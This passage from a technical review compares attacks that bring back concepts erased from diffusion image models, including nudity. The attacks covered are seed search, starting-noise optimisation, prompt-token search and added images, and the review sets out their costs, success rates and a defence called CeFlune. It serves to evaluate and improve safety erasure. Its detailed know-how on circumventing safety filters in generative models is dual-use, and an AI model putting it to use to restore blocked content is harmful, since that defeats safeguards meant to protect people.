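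Extra noise sometimes succeeded where both text searches had failed, as with "church", which returned with the same prompt and seed. Lu and colleagues present extra noise in one place as a success on gradient ascent and STEREO, but their project page says that it worked particularly for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The averages fit the project page's description much better. Extra noise beat UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD-x, ESD-u, RECE and, barely, Task Vector, and lost to it on the other three. UnlearnDiffAtk ran on only 30 prompts per concept because it needs so much computation, so small differences mean little.

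### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues designed the probes to tell guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal, a distinction that also appears in the workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, in *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?* Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the image $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ describes how well the prompt $c$ fits the image. In guidance-based avoidance, erasure changes the effect of the prompt and leaves $p(x)$ mostly unchanged. In destruction-based removal, $p(x)$ becomes very small for images of parachutes.

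Classifier guidance tests this by supplying an outside replacement for $p(c \mid x)$. If $p(x)$ is intact, guidance should bring the parachute back. The results for UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance, as does the design of both methods, which edit only the layers that process the prompt. The results for gradient ascent fit removal. The model erased this way resisted guidance, extra noise and text searches, and it completed the concept in only 3.2% of images even when the original model ran the first ten steps.

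The other methods are harder to classify. Task Vector resisted text searches and completed only 6.1% of images that the original model had started in the same way, but classifier guidance still brought back what it had erased. RECE completed 45.4%, although UnlearnDiffAtk had little success against it. STEREO completed 3.2% when the original model ran five steps and 21.2% when it ran ten. ESD-u, which trains layers that do not read the prompt directly, fell between UCE and gradient ascent, with 36.9% after ten steps. Shi and colleagues, who added missing internal features back to erased models, also found ESD-u harder to reverse on some objects. They restored cats in 74% of test images after ESD-x and 76% after UCE, but only 10% after ESD-u.

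Lu and colleagues also examined what a model generates in place of the erased concept. As they increased the strength of erasure, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent replacement, while ESD produced varied images. They interpreted the consistent replacement as a sign of removal, since the prompt still guides the model towards the concept and the model produces the closest thing it still can. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because an avoidance method can also redirect every prompt to the same substitute.

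Their inpainting test is an even weaker measure of accuracy. Each erased model had to fill a white square in the middle of an image of the concept, and the detector recognized the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the square covered only about a fifth of the image, so the detector may have recognized the concept from the part that was already there. CLIP scores on the filled square alone avoid this problem, and they ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model.

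Overall, Lu and colleagues think most existing methods rely on avoidance. The fine-tuning study *Erased or Dormant?* supports a similar view with a theoretical argument that the revived models' weights stay close to the original weights. However, this is not strong evidence that the knowledge is intact, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the images.

The results look more like a scale than two separate categories. Each probe tests whether an outside push is strong enough to overcome the erasure, and none measures $p(x)$ directly. A low $p(x)$ doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. A model could make parachutes extremely unlikely and still have most of the features needed to draw one, so a stronger or better-aimed push might succeed. The evidence for gradient ascent therefore doesn't justify the word "removal".

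### The missing experiment

No published study appears to backpropagate a classifier or CLIP score through the full sampler of an erased model to its starting noise. Zhou and colleagues did this only on an ordinary model, and IVO's gradient does not pass through the sampler. Rusanovsky and colleagues found many different starting noises that reproduce each image of an erased concept, but they needed the image to find them.

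Classifier-guided probing comes closest, because the gradient of a concept score drives an erased model from the start of sampling to the end. The two approaches are closely related when the sampler adds fresh noise. Pushing the latent by $\delta_t$ after a step has the same effect as replacing the fresh noise $\xi_t$ with

$$\xi_t + \frac{\delta_t}{\eta\,\tau_t}$$

Guidance is then a way of choosing the fresh noise one step at a time. Tang and colleagues used the full gradient to optimize the fresh noise from all steps together with the starting noise. The deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise $z_T$ is the only noise left to choose.

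Success with guidance does not guarantee that a working starting noise exists. Guidance can correct the latent each time the erased model steers it away from the concept, whereas tuned starting noise gets no correction during the 50 steps. Failure with guidance doesn't rule out success with tuned noise either, since a gradient that accounts for only the next step can miss a start that leads to the concept later.

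The compute required may be one reason nobody has published the experiment. For a single erased model, optimizing the noise for 13 concepts with 100 prompts each, at 100 updates per prompt, would take as much compute as generating about 520,000 images. Lu and colleagues generated a little over 100,000 images in their whole study. A test on 30 parachute prompts would take only as much compute as generating 12,000 images.

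## Searching over seeds without gradients

The simplest way to look for starting noise that brings back an erased concept is to generate more images with new seeds. If each image shows the concept with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In the November 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, the ESD model leaked a parachute in 10% of images. At that rate, trying 22 seeds gives a 90% chance of at least one parachute. The same chance takes 7 seeds for UCE, which leaked in 29.5% of images, and 153 for STEREO, which leaked in 1.5%. For a small leak rate $p$, the number of seeds needed is about $2.3/p$. The tester only has to be able to generate more images, and doesn't need gradients, the weights or any control over the noise.

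### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every prompt leaks equally often. If half of the parachute prompts instead leaked in 20% of images and the other half never did, the average would still be 10%. But 22 seeds would then succeed on just under half of the prompts instead of 90%, and more seeds would hardly help. Whenever prompts differ, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates how many prompts will eventually leak. The November rates seem to come from one image per prompt, so we can't tell from them how much the prompts differ.

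*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* sampled erased models repeatedly, using ordinary random noise and unchanged prompts. The erased concept appeared in nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images. On prompts that had looked safe with the benchmark's fixed seed, other seeds brought nudity back in up to 55% of images, depending on the erasure method. Choosing prompts that had already given one clean image should favour those less likely to produce nudity, so for the worst method a single clean image was almost no evidence that a prompt was safe.

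The remedy in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* is to use a seed search during erasure. The program generates images from a batch of random noises, and a classifier gives each image a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1 for the concept. Each noise then counts in the training loss with weight

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\frac1N\sum_j A_j}$$

so the updates concentrate on noises that still produce the concept. Averaged over four erasure methods, this reduced the return of nudity under new seeds by 67.2%.

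The leak rate is also uncertain. CPE, an erasure method that adds small gates to the attention layers, leaked no parachutes in 200 images, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, since $0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$. STEREO's 1.5% is three images out of 200, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%. A 90% chance of at least one leak from STEREO could therefore require anywhere from 53 to about 740 seeds.

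Detector errors accumulate over seeds too. If a detector wrongly reports a parachute in one image out of 200, the chance of at least one false report is about 10% over 22 seeds and 54% over 153. Missed parachutes do less harm, because the search can still find one at a later seed. A person can remove most of the false reports by checking the few images that the detector flagged.

### How far random seeds can reach

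A tester with a graded score, such as CLIP similarity to the word "parachute", can compare failed images and keep the most promising one. But trying more random seeds improves the best score slowly. In the linear example, where the score depends only on the noise's component along one direction, the highest of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2, and the highest of a million averages 4.9, compared with 128 for an optimizer with the gradient.

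Results on an ordinary model are consistent with this. Tang and colleagues needed about two seconds per image with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their ten minutes of random sampling produced roughly 300 images. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the rise from 5.37 to 6.53 implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. The 8.59 that they reached with gradients would then be about eight standard deviations above the mean, too high to reach with any practical number of seeds. A parachute that appears in one image out of 50 is much easier to find by random sampling.

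### Building on the best attempts

A tester who can supply the whole noise array can use the results of earlier attempts. The simplest such method, often called zero-order search, starts from a random array, tries several small changes to it, keeps the version with the best score, and repeats.

In the linear example, if the tester makes one change at a time, keeps it only when it helps and always chooses the ideal step size, the component grows to about $\sqrt{0.4k}$ after $k$ images. That is about 20 after 1,000 images, compared with 3.2 when using a fresh random seed for each image.

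Real samplers may be much less favourable, since small changes to the noise help only if noises near a promising one are also promising. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* maps the classifier's scores over the noise and shows distinct peaks, but these are weak evidence that leaks cluster. The map flattens 4,000 random arrays into two dimensions with t-SNE and interpolates between their scores. Independent draws of this size are all about equally far apart, so t-SNE has no real neighbourhoods to preserve, and interpolation would create peaks even if the scores were unrelated to position. Song and colleagues observed that blended noises give blended images, which is better evidence that neighbouring noises behave alike. Even so, in tests by Kim and colleagues, the gradient-free search ZeNO barely beat the best of 800 random noises when both methods used the same amount of compute.

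Evolutionary search keeps many candidates at once. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) tried two kinds on ordinary models in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random noise arrays, keeps those with the best scores, combines pairs of them and makes small random changes. Combining two independent draws by taking each number at random from one or the other gives another ordinary-looking draw. An evolution strategy stores only a mean and a spread, draws candidates from that distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. Jajal and colleagues started the mean at a random draw and kept the spread small, because otherwise the images deteriorated.

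They also tried rotating one fixed array instead of editing it. Rotation preserves length exactly, which they say keeps the noise in the region that random draws occupy. But rotation can turn an array into any other array of the same length, including ones that random sampling would never produce.

The main test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 16 candidates for 15 rounds, or 240 images per prompt. Jajal and colleagues report that their methods scored higher than random search, zero-order search and the gradient method of Tang and colleagues. The genetic algorithms tended to stall once their candidates became too similar, while the evolution strategies kept improving over longer runs.

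Jajal and colleagues also report that evolution needed 55% to 76% less GPU memory than the gradient methods and 72% to 80% less time. The time comparison requires each method to produce the same number of good images, which favors evolution because it improves a whole population together, while a gradient method must optimize each image separately. A tester who wants only one image of a parachute gets no benefit from the other 15 in a population of 16. Each evolutionary round still takes as much computation as generating 16 images, while one gradient update takes about as much as generating 4.

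### Estimating the gradient from scores

Another approach treats the whole generator as a function that returns a score, and estimates its gradient from random changes to the noise:

$$\hat g = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s(z_T+\mu\xi_i)-s(z_T)}{\mu}\,\xi_i$$

Here $s(z_T)$ is the score of the image made from $z_T$, each $\xi_i$ is a random array and $\mu$ is a small constant. The estimate shifts towards changes that raise the score and away from changes that lower it.

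The difficulty is the number of dimensions, $d = 16{,}384$. Changing one number at a time would take 16,385 images for a single gradient. Random changes need fewer, but each one points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. When the score is close to linear, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d}}$$

With 100 images, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.08, so nearly all of a step in the estimated direction is wasted. Reaching 0.5 takes about 5,500 images, whereas backpropagation computes the exact gradient with roughly the computation needed to generate four. In a linear problem, one estimate would be enough, and even a poor one would be useful, since 1,000 images would let the noise reach a component of about 31 along the true gradient. With a real sampler, the gradient changes as the noise moves, so the program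 has to estimate it again after each update.

This was the slowest option in the tests by Tang and colleagues, and its results fluctuated so much that they plotted the best score so far instead of the current one.

A search that uses failed seeds to choose new ones also needs a score that distinguishes between failures. A detector that returns only "parachute" or "no parachute" gives every failure the same score. Until the first success, zero-order search therefore moves at random, evolutionary search has no basis for selection, and the estimated gradient is zero. A classifier's log-probability or a CLIP score can distinguish between failures, but the search may then exploit the scoring model's errors, as gradient methods do.

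### Choosing fresh noise at every step

Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, left the starting noise random and searched over the fresh noise that a random sampler adds at each step. Their method, called ε-greedy, works as follows:

1. At each sampling step, draw a random noise array.
2. Make four candidates. Each has a 40% chance of being an entirely new draw and otherwise lies near the current array.
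3. For each candidate, predict the finished image in one network evaluation and score it.
4. Keep the best candidate, and repeat from step 2 until there have been 20 rounds.
5. Use the final array for this sampling step, then continue to the next.

The comparison also included zero-order search without the new draws, and two methods that choose among a fixed set of four noises at each step. Of these two, beam search keeps the most promising partial images, while Monte Carlo tree search completes many partial images to learn which early choices lead to better results. The table gives results for EDM, a small model trained on ImageNet, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The evaluation counts are for EDM, and the CLIP scores are on a 0–100 scale.

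| Method | Network evaluations | Classifier probability, EDM | CLIP score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary image | 18 | 0.378 | 24.6 |
| Best of 4 images | 72 | 0.546 | 26.7 |
| Beam search | 144 | 0.554 | 26.8 |
| Zero-order search | 1,440 | 0.626 | 26.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 3,888 | 0.967 | 28.9 |
| ε-greedy | 1,440 | 0.989 | 29.7 |

Zero-order search did little better than the best of four images despite using 20 times as many evaluations. Adding new random draws improved the results substantially. At the start of sampling, ε-greedy always chose a new draw over a small change, and small changes helped mainly in the middle. Ramesh and Mardani found that the score was most sensitive to the latent at those middle steps. Early on, the predicted image is also too vague to guide the search much.

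The table makes ε-greedy look somewhat better than it should, because its 1,440 evaluations on EDM would be enough to generate 80 ordinary images, not four. Ramesh and Mardani report that ε-greedy also improved fastest when they gave every method more evaluations. They list the same evaluation counts for Stable Diffusion, but with 50 guided steps ε-greedy would need 8,000, which is again enough for 80 ordinary images.

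The same classifier or CLIP model guided the search and scored the result, so some of the gain may reflect errors in that model. In another test, which rewarded brightness on EDM, ε-greedy raised average brightness from 0.50 to 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1, so the images were almost blank white. If the extra noise can push a model that far from ordinary pictures, finding a parachute this way would not prove that the erased model could generate one by itself.

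The search needs no gradients, but the tester has to score partial images and replace the noise inside the sampler. In practice, the tester has to run the model themselves or use an unusually open service.

### Gradient-free tests on erased models

Nobody seems to have published a zero-order or evolutionary search over the starting noise of an erased model. The existing evidence comes from simply repeating the generation, as in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, and from the 24 images per prompt that Lu and colleagues generated with extra noise during sampling.

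Testers have done more with searches that change the prompt and use only the model's outputs. In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), a language model proposes ten prompts at a time and refines them for up to ten rounds, using at most 100 images per initial prompt. It gets feedback on whether the concept appeared, how well the image matched the text and how good it looked. But generating 100 images from the original prompt with new seeds would also be a strong attack. At STEREO's leak rate for the parachute, and assuming the prompts are equally difficult, this would produce at least one parachute 78% of the time. At ESD's rate, success would be almost certain. Any prompt search should therefore be compared with this baseline.

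### Choosing a seed or supplying the noise

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise arrays, so moving from seed 41 to seed 42 does not make a small change to the noise. A tester who controls only the seed therefore cannot use zero-order search, evolution or estimated gradients, and can only try one seed after another.

The number of seeds is also limited. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, point out that PyTorch, the software library behind most of these models, allows only $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion, when it draws the noise on a CPU. They use this weakness to recover the seed behind an image and then steal its prompt. The limit also restricts what a tester can find by searching seeds. The best of all 4.3 billion noise arrays would reach only about 6.3 standard deviations along a chosen direction, and generating an image from every array, at two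 seconds per image, would take one GPU about 270 years.

The noises that Rusanovsky and colleagues found by inversion lie far outside this range. The average cosine distance between noises that reproduced the same image was 0.58 for Van Gogh's style and 0.69 for the tench, whereas two random draws would have a distance very close to 1. A distance of 0.58 means one array has a component of about 54 along the direction of the other, and no seed would come near that. Reproducing one particular picture is far harder than producing any parachute, though.

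If a hosted service accepts a seed, a user can repeat a success exactly or try the same seed with a different prompt. The service has little reason to accept a full noise array, and it can limit the number of images or run its own detector on the output. Someone who downloads the model faces none of these limits and can supply any noise array.

A successful seed is easier to share than optimized noise. Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and noise generator can reproduce the image from one integer. An optimized array for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a file of about 64 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, and it works only in software that accepts it.

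### Moving optimized noise to other models

A user of a hosted service could still benefit if noise optimized on a downloadable model also worked on the hosted one. In the May 2026 version of IVO, Li and colleagues store successful noise arrays and reuse them in later attacks on the erased model. They do not measure how often a stored array works for a new prompt without further optimization, so the benefit of reuse is unclear.

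They also tried the stored arrays on three newer models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. The defence was SLD-strong, which steers each image away from unwanted content during sampling rather than erasing anything from the model's weights. The comparison attack, Ring-A-Bell, changes the prompt.

| Model | IVO's stored noise | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 48% | 52% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 60% | 58% |
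| Flux | 76% | 96% |

Li and colleagues describe the two attacks as comparable, which is fair for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 but not for Flux. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per model. The difference would then be only two prompts on SDXL and one on Stable Diffusion 3. IVO's images matched their prompts better on all three models, with CLIP scores of 25.9 to 30.6 against 17.2 to 21.3, as expected because IVO leaves the prompt unchanged.

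The test did not transfer starting noise in the strict sense. The newer models use latents of a different shape, so an array from Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not fit. Li and colleagues decoded each stored array into a picture, which they call a noise image, and gave this to the new model along with the prompt. In the usual form of image input, the model's own encoder turns the picture into a latent $z_0$, and the program adds random noise $\xi$ before sampling begins at some intermediate step $t$:

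$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\xi$$

(Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux mix the two parts with different weights.) The starting latent then contains a transformed version of the picture plus unoptimized noise. Any effect could come from colours or faint shapes in the picture, especially since IVO's arrays originally came from photographs of the concept. A user can often supply such a picture to a hosted service, but this gives much less control than supplying $z_T$.

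The results also need a baseline without the noise image. In the November tests, SLD-strong on Stable Diffusion 3 let through nudity in 40.5% of images and parachutes in 54.5% with no attack. The prompts differed, so these rates are a rough guide, but they make 60% look much less impressive. A proper comparison would use the same prompts with no image, with decoded random noise, and with the original photograph.

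It would be simpler to test whether optimized noise transfers between two erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, because their latents have the same shape. A tester could optimize an array on the ESD model and give it unchanged to the UCE model. If it produced parachutes there more often than random noise did, the optimized noise would have transferred. If the array began as an inverted photograph, though, the result could still be due to the photograph.

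## Cost, success and access compared

Besides optimizing the starting noise, a tester who has the weights of an erased model can search for a better prompt or give the model an image along with the prompt. Both alternatives need about as much access, so they are the natural comparisons.

### Searching over words or pictures

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, choose UnlearnDiffAtk's three to five extra tokens (words or parts of words) by treating the erased model as a classifier. A diffusion model removes noise from a picture best when the text describes that picture. The tester takes a reference image of a parachute, adds known noise $\epsilon$ to its latent to get $z_t$, and looks for the prompt $c'$ that helps the erased model most:

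$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z_t, c', t)\rVert^2$$

UnlearnDiffAtk needs neither the original model nor a separate classifier to guide it. The reference image affects the output only through the chosen tokens. Five tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000 hold at most 78 bits of information, far too little to encode a picture. If the attack makes the model generate a parachute again, the tester can therefore be fairly sure that the picture came from the model's weights.

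P4D also changes the prompt, but it compares the erased model's prediction with the original model's:

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z_t, c', t)\rVert^2$$

This is nearly the same as the first term of IVO's loss, except that P4D changes the words and IVO changes the noise.

RECALL (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*) leaves the prompt unchanged and adds an optimized image. It starts with a blend of 25% reference image and 75% random noise, encoded as a latent. At each of 50 time steps, it adds the same noise to this latent and to the reference latent, then adjusts the optimized latent so that the erased model's predictions for the two agree. The loss is zero if the two latents are identical. Every five time steps, RECALL also mixes in 5% of the reference latent. If the attack runs to the end,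 these ten mixings bring the reference's share to about 40%, not counting the initial blend.

The printed algorithm then adds noise to the finished picture's latent, up to the noise level of the first sampling step. At that step $\alpha_T$ is about 0.005 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the picture enters the starting latent with a weight of only $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$. But a latent of ordinary length, about 128, would still contribute a component of about 9 along its own direction, and random noise would almost never have one that large. So RECALL indirectly chooses the starting noise, and the picture influences the result much more than in UnlearnDiffAtk. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ten erased models, the reference picture alone, without a prompt or any optimization, produced a detected parachute 83.2% of the time, compared with 97.0% for RECALL.

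### Requirements and cost

The table compares six methods. Unmarked success rates all come from one test by Li and colleagues in November 2026. Those marked † come from tests with other prompts, models or ways of counting, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What changes | Gradients through the erased model | Also needed | Network evaluations per prompt | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
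| Full-sampler gradients | Starting noise | Yes, through every step | Classifier or CLIP | About 40,000 for 100 updates | None published on erased models |
| IVO | Starting noise | Yes, through one step | Original model, reference images | About 3,400 | 70.42% |
| Classifier guidance | Latents during sampling | No | Classifier for noisy latents | About 100 per image | 45.6% on UCE, 5.8% on STEREO † |
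| Seed search | Seed | No | Nothing | 100 per image | Nudity in up to 55% of images † |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Tokens before the prompt | Yes, through one step | Reference image | Up to 6,000, plus test images | 52.22% |
| RECALL | Latent of an added picture | Yes, through one step | Reference image | About 200 to 3,100, plus test images | 71.27% |

Every method also needs a detector or a person to decide whether the concept has appeared.

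Most of IVO's computation goes to the 3,000 evaluations that make its 30 candidate images, while its gradient updates take only about 150. Inverting the five reference images adds about 250, but a tester can reuse these inversions for every prompt about the same concept. The same total computation would allow only eight updates with the full gradient through the sampler. Stopping at the first success would reduce IVO's computation, but the November protocol always makes all 30 images.

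Li and colleagues report that IVO uses 15 GB of GPU memory at 32-bit precision. About 8.5 GB of that would hold two full copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one original and one erased, with about 1.07 billion parameters each. UnlearnDiffAtk and RECALL need only the erased model.

IVO may depend less on the original model than the table suggests. In the May version, Li and colleagues also tried erased models as the guide. When the ESD model guided the attack on itself, IVO still succeeded on 98% of prompts. In that case the two models' predictions match from the start and the optimizer should have almost nothing to do, so the inverted photograph probably explains most of the success. With STEREO as the guide, success against ESD fell to 44%. Matching the predictions of a strongly erased model seems to undo some of the photograph's effect.

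It is less certain how much compute UnlearnDiffAtk and RECALL need. Xiang and colleagues describe the standard UnlearnDiffAtk setup as 40 iterations over 50 time steps. If this means 40 at each step, the attack makes up to 2,000 updates, each requiring about three evaluations. RECALL's text describes 20 gradient iterations at each of 50 steps, but its printed algorithm computes one gradient per step and uses it 20 times, which would take far less compute.

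Measured times avoid this problem but can mislead when they leave out failed attacks. On H100 GPUs, Liu and colleagues report averages of about 65 seconds for RECALL, 140 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 260 for classifier-guided probing and 340 for P4D. These averages seem to cover only prompts on which an attack succeeded after optimization. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) timed five UnlearnDiffAtk runs against an ESD model. Two succeeded, after 85 and 384 seconds, and the other three each failed after using the full budget of more than 1,300 seconds. The average is about 235 seconds over the successes and 900 over all five runs. Averaging only the successes therefore understates an attack's running time most on the models that resist it best.

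The time per prompt also depends on how much work a tester can reuse. CCE, an attack based on Textual Inversion, took 656 seconds to train in the same timing study. The resulting embedding was then used on 900 pairs of prompts and seeds, for an average of 0.73 seconds of training per pair. UnlearnDiffAtk starts again for every pair, and IVO normally optimizes new noise for each prompt.

### Five attacks on the same erased models

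The November comparison is the fairest available because Li and colleagues used the same prompts, detectors and erased models for all five attacks. They erased six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, church, garbage truck, parachute and tench) with nine methods, and attacked each model with 80 prompts. Each percentage in the table is an average over the six concepts. They drew the 80 prompts from a set of 200 per concept, and the column without an attack uses the full set.

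| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 25.17% | 19.38% | 9.79% | 72.50% | 96.67% | 97.29% |
| ESD | 14.00% | 18.54% | 6.88% | 58.11% | 85.63% | 94.17% |
| UCE | 31.33% | 23.33% | 17.08% | 89.47% | 90.83% | 86.46% |
| ConceptPrune | 11.83% | 18.13% | 6.46% | 61.33% | 73.54% | 68.96% |
| SalUn | 13.33% | 11.25% | 4.58% | 55.55% | 71.04% | 65.00% |
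| RECE | 8.00% | 4.79% | 11.46% | 55.93% | 66.46% | 61.25% |
| STEREO | 3.67% | 2.92% | 2.92% | 24.84% | 50.21% | 59.58% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.50% | 1.67% | 3.33% | 25.65% | 62.08% | 57.50% |
| CeFlune | 3.17% | 0.00% | 3.33% | 26.59% | 45.00% | 43.54% |
| Mean | 13.00% | 11.11% | 7.31% | 52.22% | 71.27% | 70.42% |

RECALL and IVO are effectively tied. Their means differ by 37 successes out of 4,320 attempts, and RECALL did better on six of the nine models. When Li and colleagues reran IVO on ESD for their ablation, the success rate was 95.42% instead of 94.17%, a larger difference than the one between the two attacks' means.

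Ring-A-Bell and P4D did worse on average than ordinary prompts with no attack, so IVO's large lead over them means very little. For each concept, Li and colleagues used an attack's public settings if they existed and its defaults otherwise, which may not have suited these two attacks well. Xiang and colleagues test Ring-A-Bell only on nudity because its inventors designed it for that concept. One version of P4D did much better in tests by Liu and colleagues, bringing back parachutes 38.2% of the time, compared with 19.0% for ordinary prompts.

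UnlearnDiffAtk is the only prompt attack in the comparison that clearly worked. It beat IVO on UCE, which changes only how the network processes the prompt, so other words can get around the edit. Unlike the other attacks' rates, most of UnlearnDiffAtk's don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 480, which suggests that some prompts were missing from its results.

#### What the CLIP scores add

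IVO had the highest CLIP score on every erased model, with scores from 26.78 to 31.16 and a mean of 28.91. The means were 24.37 for RECALL, 23.16 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 14.60 for Ring-A-Bell and 11.17 for P4D. A close match with the original prompt makes it less likely that a successful attack only fooled the detector, because a meaningless texture classified as a parachute should match "a red parachute with white dots" poorly. An image could still match the rest of a prompt well and contain no parachute.

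Prompt attacks are at a disadvantage on this measure because the model never receives the original prompt by itself. IVO has an advantage because it uses the CLIP score to choose among its 30 candidates. RECALL keeps the prompt but scored 4.5 points lower than IVO, though some of that difference may come from failed attacks. Liu and colleagues score only successful images, and their averages for RECALL on parachutes were between 28.7 and 31.1. IVO's score is good evidence that its images usually follow the prompt, but weak evidence that they follow it more closely than RECALL's successful images do.

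#### Methods outside the comparison

The November study did not include classifier guidance, but Liu and colleagues ran the classifier-guided probe from the study by Lu and colleagues alongside RECALL and UnlearnDiffAtk. They used 50 prompts per concept on ten erased models, with the probe's default settings:

| Concept | No attack | Classifier-guided probe | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
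| Parachute | 19.0% | 38.8% | 59.8% | 97.0% |
| Church | 26.4% | 41.4% | 62.4% | 73.4% |
| Van Gogh style | 59.6% | 48.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

The probe roughly doubled the success rate for parachutes, but for Van Gogh's style it did worse than no attack. The guidance may have pushed the images away from the style, or the default strength may have been wrong for it. RECALL's advantage over UnlearnDiffAtk was large for parachutes and negligible for Van Gogh. The reference picture without a prompt never produced Van Gogh's style.

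Results from inversion attacks are even harder to compare. TINA, the method of Xiang and colleagues, inverts a picture on the erased model with an empty prompt, repeatedly correcting each step, then runs the sampler forwards. It brought back the tench in 72% of attempts against SalUn, while IVO managed 2% in its May tests. But TINA tests whether the model can reproduce a supplied picture of the fish, whereas IVO tests whether it can generate the fish from a new prompt. TINA's success also depends heavily on the extra corrections. Against ESD, standard inversion with a prompt succeeded 30% of the time, TINA with too few corrections 46%, and the full method 70%.

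### CeFlune and the most resistant models

IVO's success rate was 94.17% on ESD, 59.58% on STEREO, 57.50% on AdvUnlearn and 43.54% on CeFlune. It was highest on AEGIS, even though AEGIS uses adversarial targets during erasure.

Li and colleagues rank erasure methods in the same paper that proposes their own method, CeFlune. They use the average success rate of the five attacks, which is 23.69% for CeFlune and 28.09% for STEREO. This average includes two attacks that barely worked. Comparing the strongest attack on each model is more informative, since one successful attack is enough to bring the concept back. CeFlune still comes first on that measure, at 45.00%, followed by STEREO at 59.58% and AdvUnlearn at 62.08%.

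#### How CeFlune works

CeFlune borrows its idea from brain imaging, which finds the regions involved in a task by comparing brain activity during the task with activity at rest. CeFlune runs the original model with the prompt "parachute" and with empty text, over 60 random seeds. For each linear module (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix), it records a number at every sampling step. With the tiny threshold in the published settings, this number is very nearly

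$$\frac{\lVert h_{\text{out}}\rVert_1}{\lVert h_{\text{out}}\rVert_2} - \frac{\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert_1}{\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert_2}$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the module's input and output. The top of each fraction adds up the absolute values, and the bottom is the ordinary length. Doubling every value in $h_{\text{out}}$ changes nothing, so the formula measures how evenly the activity is spread, not how strong it is. CeFlune selects the modules whose values over time show no significant correlation between the two conditions. For the parachute it selected six modules out of 264, containing about 1% of the model's parameters.

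It then trains only these modules for 600 updates, using noisy latents of unrelated images. One loss reverses the effect of the prompt, as ESD does, and another protects the parts of the prediction that have nothing to do with the concept. A third keeps the selected modules close to their behaviour with empty text. The fourth, the repulsion loss, is

$$\cos\big(\tilde p_c - p_\varnothing,\; p_c - p_\varnothing\big)$$

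where $\tilde p_c$ is the edited model's prediction for the concept, and $p_c$ and $p_\varnothing$ are the original model's predictions with and without the prompt. Minimizing it pushes the edited model away from the direction in which the prompt used to move the prediction. IVO looks for noise that moves the prediction in exactly that direction, so CeFlune trains against something very close to IVO's own objective.

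#### The ablation

| Version of CeFlune | Erasure rate without attack | IVO's success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.83% | 43.54% |
| Same number of random modules | 67.11% | 88.61% |
| Selected modules, weights set to zero | 87.50% | 88.33% |
| No repulsion loss | 71.58% | 95.63% |

Both the choice of modules and the training affect how well CeFlune resists IVO. The repulsion loss has the largest effect, and without it CeFlune resists IVO no better than ESD does. But the weakened versions also produce erased concepts more often without any attack, which makes them easier to attack with IVO, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of finding the right modules from that of erasing more thoroughly.

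The result also depends on the loss weights. Halving the weight of the loss that protects unrelated content raised IVO's success to 57.08%, about the same as for AdvUnlearn, and doubling that weight gave 53.54%. Quadrupling the weight of the repulsion loss lowered IVO's success to 39.38%.

CeFlune's parachute-erased model produced no detected parachutes in 200 images, but its CLIP score on everyday captions fell to 19.58, from 25.75 for the original model. Some of its resistance may therefore come from general damage. CeFlune's models for the other five concepts all scored above 25.

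Li and colleagues report no attack adapted to CeFlune. IVO's loss compares predictions at one time step, on noise that still resembles an inverted photograph, and CeFlune may resist that search better than it would resist others. An adapted attack could compare predictions at several steps. It could also optimize a classifier's score through the whole sampler, which would not depend on restoring the original model's predictions.

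## Controls: what the optimization itself contributes

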